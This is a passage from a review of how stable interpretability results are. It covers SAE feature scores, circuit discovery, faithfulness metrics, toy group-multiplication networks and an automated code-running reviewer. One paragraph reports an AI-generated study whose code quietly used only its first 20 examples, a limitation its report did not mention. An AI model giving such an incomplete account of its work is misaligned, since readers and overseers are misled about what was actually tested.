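Van der Ben and colleagues warn that average scores look stable even when individual features change rank. Over the five draws for Pythia, for example, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, although the ICC was only 0.18. The average fuzzing score stayed between 0.53 and 0.54.

The simulation and purity averages were not stable, however, and they changed in a strange way:

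| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The average simulation score fell by about 0.6 between draws 2 and 4, and the two models' averages rose and fell together. If each feature had its own independent draw, the average over 159 or more features would have a standard error of only about 0.02, so something that affected all the features must have differed between draws. The code may have reused the same random numbers for every feature, so that draw 4 took the texts at the same positions in each feature's list of 100.

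The version of the ICC used for draws counts a shift shared by all features as disagreement, which lowers the ICC for the simulation scores. Removing the shift, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives an ICC of roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, both still poor. A shift that moves every feature equally also can't change the top-10 lists, but it probably exaggerates how much of the total variation comes from the draw.

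### Corpora, SAE types and the limits of the study

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to legal language may have little to respond to in computer code. The labelling model gave one Apertus feature a label about headings when shown texts from the Pile, passive constructions when shown Wikipedia and assembly code when shown GitHub. Each label could describe part of what the feature does. But scores also agreed poorly between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text, so van der Ben and colleagues attribute that disagreement mainly to sampling noise.

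The corpus also affects which features a study can include. Of the Pythia features in the corpus experiment, 258 were active at least once on the Pile but only 215 on Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating texts per feature would have reduced the 258 to 143.

Researchers often use these scores to argue that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types and found small and inconsistent differences. For Pythia, the largest gap was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and standard SAEs on simulation, but the same two types differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

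They conclude that choices about the pipeline explain more variation than the type of SAE does. The comparison favours that conclusion because it sets the combined variation from four sources against the variation from one. But the corpus alone and the draw alone each explained more variation than the SAE type for every score and both models. The exact percentages are less certain. For simulation on Pythia, the main text attributes 59% of the variation to the draw, while the appendix gives 50%.

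The study has other limits, most of which van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one layer per model, at most 267 features in any condition and a single scoring model. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases that it later scored, which may have made the labels seem less sensitive to wording. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while detection remained above 0.8 and simulation was just under 0.8. The study also did not test whether the scores measure interpretability, and a score could repeat perfectly without doing so.

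### Lists that agree across ranking scores

Other studies have found top-K lists that agree well. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for features that are more active on written reasoning than on general text. They ranked the features of a 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma 3 4B in three ways:

- by Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text, divided by their pooled standard deviation
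- by AUC, the probability that a reasoning text activates the feature more than another text does
- by how many times more often the feature is active on reasoning texts

The three top-100 lists overlapped substantially, which is not very surprising because all three scores measure the same contrast and used the same activations. A feature that happened to be unusually active on the sampled reasoning texts would probably rank higher on all three lists. The features also had to pass the same minimum thresholds before ranking. In one of the study's other experiments, with Gemma 2 9B, only 78 features passed, so any ranking score would have put the same 78 in the "top 100".

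The lists agreed much less when the texts changed. Ma and colleagues compared top-100 lists from two datasets with written reasoning, one of difficult mathematics problems and the other of questions from many fields. In each of six combinations of model and layer, the two lists shared between 11 and 32 features. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of each list still differed between the datasets. Some of this disagreement may be noise, and comparing two samples of the mathematics problems would help show how much.

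Agreement between lists is also not evidence that the features represent reasoning. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into ordinary text. This significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the listed features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

For up to 20 of the remaining features in each experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote non-reasoning texts to try to activate the feature. It also paraphrased reasoning texts to try to stop the feature activating. None of the 248 features tested this way met the study's criteria for a reasoning feature. One of them responded to first-person accounts with words such as "effectively", "first" and "thoroughly", even when the text was about stocking an office break room. A reader who saw only that feature's top reasoning examples could easily have labelled it "planning".

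### Lists that agree across datasets

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, reported top-5 and top-10 lists that were identical across two datasets. Their aim was to choose a small set of examples for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They ran the datasets UltraChat 200K and Alpaca through Gemma 3 12B and its layer 24 SAE from Gemma Scope 2, then gave each feature the score

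average activation × length of decoder vector / entropy of its non-zero activations

The entropy is higher when a feature's activation varies more, so the score favours features that are strong, common and steady. The overlap between the two datasets depended heavily on K:

| K | Overlap share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 66% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.2% |
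| 200 | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 41.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 64.3% | 1.5% |

A few features that score far above the rest would produce the perfect agreement at the top, as in the earlier example with 20 dominant features. Below them, small differences in score can change which features make the list. Random overlap is too small to explain why agreement rises again at 1,000. A broad group of features may be fairly active on both datasets, but the overlaps alone aren't enough to confirm this.

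Swift and Psounis also calculated rank correlations, which seem to contradict the overlaps. The correlation was 0.91 over all 65,536 features but −0.44 for the top 500. They explain that the negative values are an artefact of giving every feature missing from one list the rank K + 1. A feature on only one list then has a good rank in one dataset and the worst possible rank in the other, which lowers the correlation even when the two full rankings are similar.

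They suggest that the agreement may reflect features associated with following instructions. The features' labels offer little support for this. Neuronpedia describes the top feature as "possessive 's" and the second and fourth as being about numbers and quotation marks, and it has no description for the third. For three of the four, the site had no example activations to check a label against. Features score higher if they are strongly active on average, so the top features may just be ones that are active on almost any text. Ranking the features on a third dataset, one without instructions, such as news articles, would test this.

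### Why the results are compatible

Van der Ben and colleagues ranked features by how well a language model could use their labels, based on perhaps ten or twenty texts per feature. Swift and Psounis ranked features by activation over whole datasets, one of which contains about 200,000 conversations. Averaging over so much text removes most of the sampling noise, and their ranking avoids the noise that a language model's judgment would add.

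The choice of score also affects how widely the features' values are spread. Some features may be active hundreds of times more often than others, so the top of a ranking by activation frequency is easy to reproduce. Detection scores mostly fall within a narrow range, so a small error can move a feature from the top of the list to the middle. Stability therefore depends on the score and sample size as well as the dictionary, and the result of one of these studies can't be used to predict the result of the other.

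### Labels for models that have learned nothing

Even a reliable score would be misleading if features could score well without representing anything the model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some models had their weights from before training, while others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, had Llama 3.1 70B label them and calculated fuzzing scores.

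At larger model sizes, random and trained models often had similar average label scores. The gap was wider at smaller sizes, which fits an earlier result in which Bricken and colleagues used label scores to distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for random and trained models.

Heap and colleagues also included a control in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. Its scores were near chance, so the pipeline doesn't give every model good scores. In most of the other random models, each word always entered the network as the same vector. An SAE can then learn a latent for that word, and the labelling model can describe it accurately even though the network has learned nothing about language.

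The latents of the random models tended to be simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In random models, it was generally lower and did not show this increase. Reporting this spread alongside the label scores would therefore make it easier to notice when features only detect individual words.

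This result concerns averages over 100 latents, so unstable individual fuzzing scores are not a strong objection to it. The result makes a high average score weak evidence of learned computation unless the same pipeline gives a clearly lower score to a random version of the model. The features of trained models may still be meaningful.

### Dictionaries that have learned very little

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. In a third version, called soft-frozen, the decoder vectors can move only slightly.

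One test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The frozen versions did modestly worse than the trained SAEs, while the soft-frozen version closely matched trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes did better. In another test, which uses five latents to detect a concept, the frozen versions were only 3–8% behind the trained SAEs.

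These baselines are only partly random, because the rest of the SAE still learns from the data. A trained encoder might make up for much of what a random decoder lacks. But the small gaps show that an SAE can reconstruct activations and detect concepts well without learning many of the directions that researchers later label and steer with.

Tests of a feature's effect on the model may be stricter, since no match with a random-decoder SAE passed Karl Li's output test in the previous section. That test compared features between two SAEs, so it doesn't measure whether the random directions have interpretable effects of their own. But it suggests that interventions can reveal differences that don't show up in reconstruction scores.

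## How circuits change with the data and the method of analysis

Researchers find most circuits by intervening on the model itself, so these circuits don't depend on a trained dictionary. They still depend on which prompts the researchers use, how they score each part of the model and how many parts they keep.

### From scores to a circuit

The search for a circuit starts with a graph of the model. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each attention head count separately.

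Researchers then choose a task and pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different right answer. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) gives the example of "The keys on the cabinet", which needs a plural verb, and "The key on the cabinet", which needs a singular one. A metric measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, often as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

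To score an edge, researchers run the clean prompt but give that one edge its activation from the corrupted run:

score = metric with the edge corrupted − metric on the clean prompt

Scoring every edge of GPT-2 Small this way takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt, so most studies estimate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with that activation. EAP-IG, a more accurate version, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

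Researchers average each edge's score over all the prompts, keep the edges whose scores are furthest from zero and drop any that no longer connect to the rest. The cut-off can be a number of edges, a percentage or a minimum score. In each case, the circuit is essentially a list of the top K edges, with K determined by the cut-off.

Small changes in the scores can therefore change the circuit a lot. Suppose K is 3 and five edges have scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29. If a new sample of prompts swaps the third and fourth scores, no score changes by more than 0.01, but the Jaccard index between the old and new circuits is only 2/4, or 0.5.

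Finally, researchers run the clean prompts with everything outside the circuit held at its corrupted value. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that remains.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

In 2024, researchers already knew that this last step was fragile. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested a well-known circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

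Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. To measure this, they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts, except at the token positions that belonged to the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised the score.
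- Using activations from a single other prompt instead of an average lowered it.
- Replacing activations at every token position also lowered it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Replacing edges at specific positions, the method that best fits the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%.

The percentage of a model's logit difference that a circuit recovers can depend even on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3.2 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.1/2.25, or 93%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%.

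The 140% comes mostly from the second prompt because the model has only a weak preference on it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that weak preferences explain most of the extreme scores on individual prompts, and it recommends dividing the averages. On one prompt, the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but that of a larger circuit was about 80 away from it.

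The replacement value also affects what the circuit has to do. Setting a head's output to zero removes all its information, while replacing it with an average over similar prompts keeps whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The edge belongs in the circuit if researchers replace activations with zeros, but not if they replace them with activations from other prompts. Three automatic search methods that had seemed to miss part of the circuit recovered it perfectly once researchers defined the reference circuit with the same kind of replacement as the search.

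### Circuits from resampled prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measures how much it varies. They studied GPT-2 Small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than tasks. In greater-than, the model has to complete a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

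For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and ran the whole EAP-IG search on each. This table gives the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. The circuit error, in brackets, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs:

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
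| IOI | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

The overall mean was 0.561. GPT-2 Small's perfect score on verb agreement is not very informative, because that circuit appears to have only one edge. Without that score, the mean would be about 0.50.

On IOI and verb agreement, the Llama circuits disagree with the full model on at least 66% of prompts. Those circuits don't reproduce the behaviour, so their instability is weak evidence about whether the model has a stable mechanism for it. The greater-than results are better evidence, since those circuits are fairly accurate but overlap by only 0.33 to 0.42.

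Méloux, Portet and Peyrard also calculated exact scores for GPT-2 Small. An edge's score typically varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the estimate adds noise of its own. Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is still enough to reorder edges with similar scores near the cut-off.

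Circuits overlapped more when the researchers used new datasets for the same task (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But the datasets probably differed in other ways, because the base Llama model's circuit error on IOI was 66% with bootstrap samples and 15% with the new datasets.

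### Method settings and circuit size

The same researchers kept the prompts fixed and changed the search settings. They ran two versions of EAP-IG on the instruction-tuned Llama for the greater-than task. One version took the median score over prompts and the other took the sum, and the two also used different replacement values. The resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.086, but their circuit errors were 20% and 19%, so very different circuits can do about equally well on this test.

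Part of the disagreement comes from the circuits' different sizes. They had 10 and 28 edges, so their Jaccard index could not have exceeded 0.36. Their actual index of 0.086 means they shared three edges. The sizes differed more for the base Llama model on IOI, where one setting gave a circuit of 7 edges and another gave one of 448. The Jaccard index of those two circuits was 0.016, as it would be if the larger contained all seven edges of the smaller. Comparing methods at the same number of edges would separate differences in which edges they select from differences in how many they keep.

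Some edges appear consistently. Across 330 GPT-2 Small circuits for the greater-than task, found with many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. In the published ranking, four edges appear in more than 80% of the circuits, although a caption in the paper gives the number as seven. These results would fit a small, stable core of edges, with the rest varying between circuits.

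Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. This is a strict test for small circuits. Replacing one edge lowers the index to 5/7, or 0.71, in a six-edge circuit, but only to 0.99 in a 200-edge circuit.

### A different estimator

In June 2026, Wu and colleagues argued that some of this variance comes from EAP-IG itself. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and gives the gradient at each step equal weight, even though an edge's activation may change much more in some steps than in others. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step.

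An example from their proof shows the difference. Edges P and Q feed into the output separately, and the input moves in three steps:

| Step | P moves by | Gradient for P | Q moves by | Gradient for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

P changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and Q changes it by 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement by the average gradient, which gives P a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 and Q a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1. It therefore ranks the less important edge first. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, but the ranking is the same.)

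Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up, as they do here. Because effects in a real network also interact, the team tested CEAP on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared circuits with the same number of edges. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's, or about as much, but were not consistently more faithful. The paper shows the gains in overlap only in graphs.

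### Mixed prompt templates

The reply attributes another part of the variance to the prompts. Researchers usually generate prompts from several templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [noun] [verb] and" for verb agreement, and average the scores over all the prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and hardly any between circuits in different groups.

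An average over both groups mixes edges from two circuits, and the mixture can change with the proportions of the templates. Averaging could also explain why Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found high overlap between paraphrased datasets, because an average over many prompts can be stable even if it doesn't describe how the model handles any one of them.

Such circuits may not transfer to other prompts. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for a prompt about senators who like television and applied it to a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent". With the full model, the correct verb form was more probable than the wrong one by 0.12, but with the other prompt's circuit, the wrong form was more probable by 0.22. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

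The difference between phrasings is sometimes smaller. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits made up of the top 5% of edges for versions of a task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject matter. The average Jaccard index between circuits ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, far above the 0.03 expected for random circuits of that size.

### Changing seven choices together

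These studies mostly vary one or two choices at a time. In August 2026, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, crossed seven of them for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small:

- how the search scores edges
- what replaces the activations it removes
- how it corrupts the prompts
- which metric evaluates the circuit
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the version of the prompts
- the seed, which selects the sample of prompts

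Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would give compatible explanations in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. The study therefore used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (small, medium or large).

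The study reports instability, which runs in the opposite direction to the Jaccard index. Zero means that two analyses always agree, and one means that they never do:

| Comparison between two analyses | Instability |
|---|---|
| Edges (1 minus the Jaccard index) | 0.860 |
| Statements (probability that they differ) | 0.732 |
| Statements, for circuits of equal size | 0.275 |
| Statements, for random circuits of equal size | 0.423 |
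| Answers (share of prompts where only one circuit is right) | 0.397 |

The often-quoted comparison of 0.2746 with 0.4230 therefore concerns statements, not edges. The edges agreed much less, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04.

Real circuits led to more consistent statements than random ones of the same size, so the search does better than chance. But both figures include 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges, which always led to the same statement. Without these, Mahale's results by size imply an instability of about 0.45 for real circuits and 0.70 for random ones.

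The comparison also reverses for circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges. Random circuits of that size touch nearly every head and MLP, so their statements hardly ever change, while the statements for real circuits differed 43% to 57% of the time. When Mahale pooled all sizes, random circuits looked more stable.

No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the metric reduced it most, but still left an instability of 0.594 for statements. Fixing the seed made almost no difference. This is compatible with the bootstrap results, because a different sample of prompts can change many edges without moving the circuit from early layers to late ones.

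### Whether different circuits do the same work

Different edges would matter less if the circuits behaved alike. Mahale compared their answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would have agreed almost as often (kappa = 0.015). Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

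This evidence is weaker for small circuits. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, close to random guessing between two names, so we shouldn't expect two such circuits to agree beyond chance. But kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the largest circuits. These were right about 95% of the time and made their few mistakes on different prompts.

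The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M. The threshold rule also excluded more than half of the combinations, which left one of the four metrics with 52% of the remaining circuits instead of the intended 25%. The overall percentages therefore partly reflect that metric.

### The claim that two tasks share 78% of their heads

Researchers also use overlap to argue that a model reuses one mechanism for different tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. They traced each circuit backwards from the output, keeping the top 2% of attention heads at each stage. The circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%.

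The 32 heads must be all those in either circuit, because four heads appeared only in the IOI circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit. The 78% is therefore a Jaccard index. The shared heads make up 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the Colored Objects circuit.

GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would have a Jaccard index of about 4%. Unrelated tasks make a better baseline than random sets, as they do for feature lists. Merullo and colleagues examined greater-than and a task about capital cities, and reported overlaps of 17% to 25% with the original circuits. Those percentages divide the overlap by the size of the new circuit and include its MLPs. The Jaccard index for heads alone is about 9% to 13%, which widens the gap with the 78%.

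It would also help to know how much the IOI circuit changes when researchers repeat the search with new prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes this kind of check for models that rate texts. In Gemma-3-12B, circuits found from two halves of the data for one rating task overlapped at least as much as circuits for different rating tasks.

Random baselines should match the circuits' layers as well as their size. *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives such baselines for circuits found with different seeds. For neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B, the Jaccard index was 0.72 on questions about diagrams and 0.28 on questions about whether an object is in a picture, compared with 0.64 and 0.06 for the matched random circuits. The two results are almost the same as a share of the largest possible improvement over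 chance (0.22 and 0.23).

The best evidence for a shared mechanism in GPT-2 Medium comes from an intervention on four heads that help with IOI but were not helping with Colored Objects. When Merullo and colleagues made these heads attend to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit, accuracy on Colored Objects rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. But the overlap did not hold in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads still had similar roles.

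### Later work on shared components

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that high overlap between two tasks' circuits may not indicate anything specific to those two tasks. They studied six tasks in five models and built each circuit from the heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, whether or not the tasks were related. Switching methods had a larger effect than switching tasks, since circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, had an average index of only 0.23.

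Removing another task's circuit also reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with relevance patching. Much of the overlap came from MLPs, which made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma 2 models. This shows why Merullo and colleagues needed to test unrelated tasks, though it doesn't refute their 78% overlap, because they counted only attention heads.

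By contrast, circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In a typical case, the neurons that ranked highly on at least half of the prompts made up about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt.

Circuits can also work similarly even when they overlap little. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models and found few shared edges, even among tasks that all concern grammar and word form. But the circuits for these formal tasks worked better on each other's tasks than on tasks such as reasoning or recalling facts.

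## What audits and replications of published work have found

Most of the experiments described so far varied a seed, a sample or a setting to see how much a result would change. Other researchers have checked whether published findings hold. These checks are less common, and the most thorough one was done on a very small network.

### Two explanations of one network

Two research teams trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements of five objects and predict the result of doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group, and this one is named S₅.

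Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each rearrangement a, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network stores ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In the network they studied most closely, the scores predicted from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

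Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that the neurons sort rearrangements into classes instead. In a simplified version of their example, the first rearrangement moves object 5 to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 1. One neuron adds a number for j to a number for k:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
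| Number for j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero only if j = k, which means that object 5 ends up in place 1. If the neuron is active, object 5 is somewhere else. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs other neurons to detect them. With 25 such combinations of object and place, the network can identify any rearrangement. The classes are called cosets, and each family of cosets comes from a subgroup, a smaller group inside the full one.

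### Why the two analyses were hard to compare

The training setup doesn't explain the disagreement, because Stander and colleagues deliberately copied it. The differences were in the analysis:

| | Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One for S₅ in detail, then seven groups with four seeds each | 128 for S₅ and 100 for S₆ |
| Pattern sought | Directions matching the entries of representation matrices | Neurons with constant inputs within each coset |
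| Measure | Share of variance explained | Variance remaining within cosets |
| Parts removed as a test | Directions spread over many neurons | Whole neurons |

Each team's measure could support its own explanation without ruling out the other team's. Stander and colleagues showed that the logits of a network that counts shared cosets would also correlate with the traces, so the 84.8% fits both explanations. They could not find the matrix multiplication itself, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number.

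They also tested their account by intervening on the network, but those tests turned out to be less decisive than they seemed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. That group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account can't apply. The interventions had the same kinds of effect anyway:

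| Intervention | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

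Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence for cosets.

### How a third paper reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that two earlier accounts, one by Chughtai and colleagues and one by Stander and colleagues, were both right about individual neurons. All the networks they examined had both the representation pattern and the coset pattern. But the first account did not explain how ReLU performs the multiplication, and the second did not explain which numbers the neurons assign to each coset or how the output weights use them.

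The missing piece was a small set of vectors that the representation matrices only rearrange. For the representation of S₅ that networks learn most often, apart from the simplest one, there are five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs (b, b′), and its input is

b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′

where x and y are the two rearrangements and a is a vector shared by all the neurons. The first term is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as the representation account requires. It can also take only five values, because ρ(x) just moves the five vectors around, and this produces the coset pattern. The example neuron fits the formula if the five values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The formula also explains why its two rows contain the same numbers with opposite signs.

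It also explains a result from the original paper, in which Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs 5 vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads in the idealised network by more than that difference, the real network must also be correct. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, and on average it took about a third as long as trying every input. A similar program based on cosets could not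 guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network.

A 0% guarantee doesn't refute the coset account, because the program uses the worst case for anything an explanation doesn't specify. The new explanation is also incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks. In many of the others, the vector a varied between neurons or some of the pairs were missing.

Two careful teams studied the same kind of network, with every possible input available, and still reached incompatible conclusions. They disagreed about those conclusions, not about whether anyone could rerun the code. Explanations of language models deserve at least as much caution, because nobody can check every input to a language model.

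### An agent that runs the code

Reviewers often lack the time to run a paper's code. In *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues presented MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It runs a project's code and checks whether the plan, code and conclusions agree. A new session then repeats the experiment without seeing the report, and another agent compares the results, allowing a difference of 5%. The system also tests whether the finding holds on a new model and new data.

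The team tested it on 30 interpretability projects, but only 10 were repositories from human-written papers. An AI research agent produced the other 20, half to replicate known results and half to answer open questions. The overall percentages therefore mostly reflect AI-generated research.

Code failures were the most common. Checks of code quality failed 60% of the time, typically because packages were missing or arrays had the wrong shape. One human-written repository, for a study of how models track beliefs, contained a notebook that would not open because of a missing brace. Another, for a study of erasing concepts from models, had no code for two of the reported analyses.

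A reproduction fails when the code runs but gives a different result. An AI-generated study of how GPT-2 completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it tried to reproduce the result. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The human judge found no problem with the study.

Only the human-written repositories had findings that failed to generalise. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code written for particular architectures, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the finding is false elsewhere. A pass is also weak evidence, because it requires only one successful example.

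More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this doesn't mean that 90% of the results were irreproducible. Some checks test whether the code repeats itself or contains unnecessary steps. Each project also went through the system three times, and a failure in any run counted. If each check wrongly failed 2% of the time and the errors were independent, about 45% of flawless projects would fail at least one of ten checks over three runs.

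### How far to trust the automated reviewer

MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges on 86.4% of checks for the AI replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. Versions that could not run code agreed with the judges only about 45% of the time. But most checks are passes, so some agreement is expected by chance. If the agent and the judges each passed about 76% of checks at random, they would agree 64% of the time. Correcting for this gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

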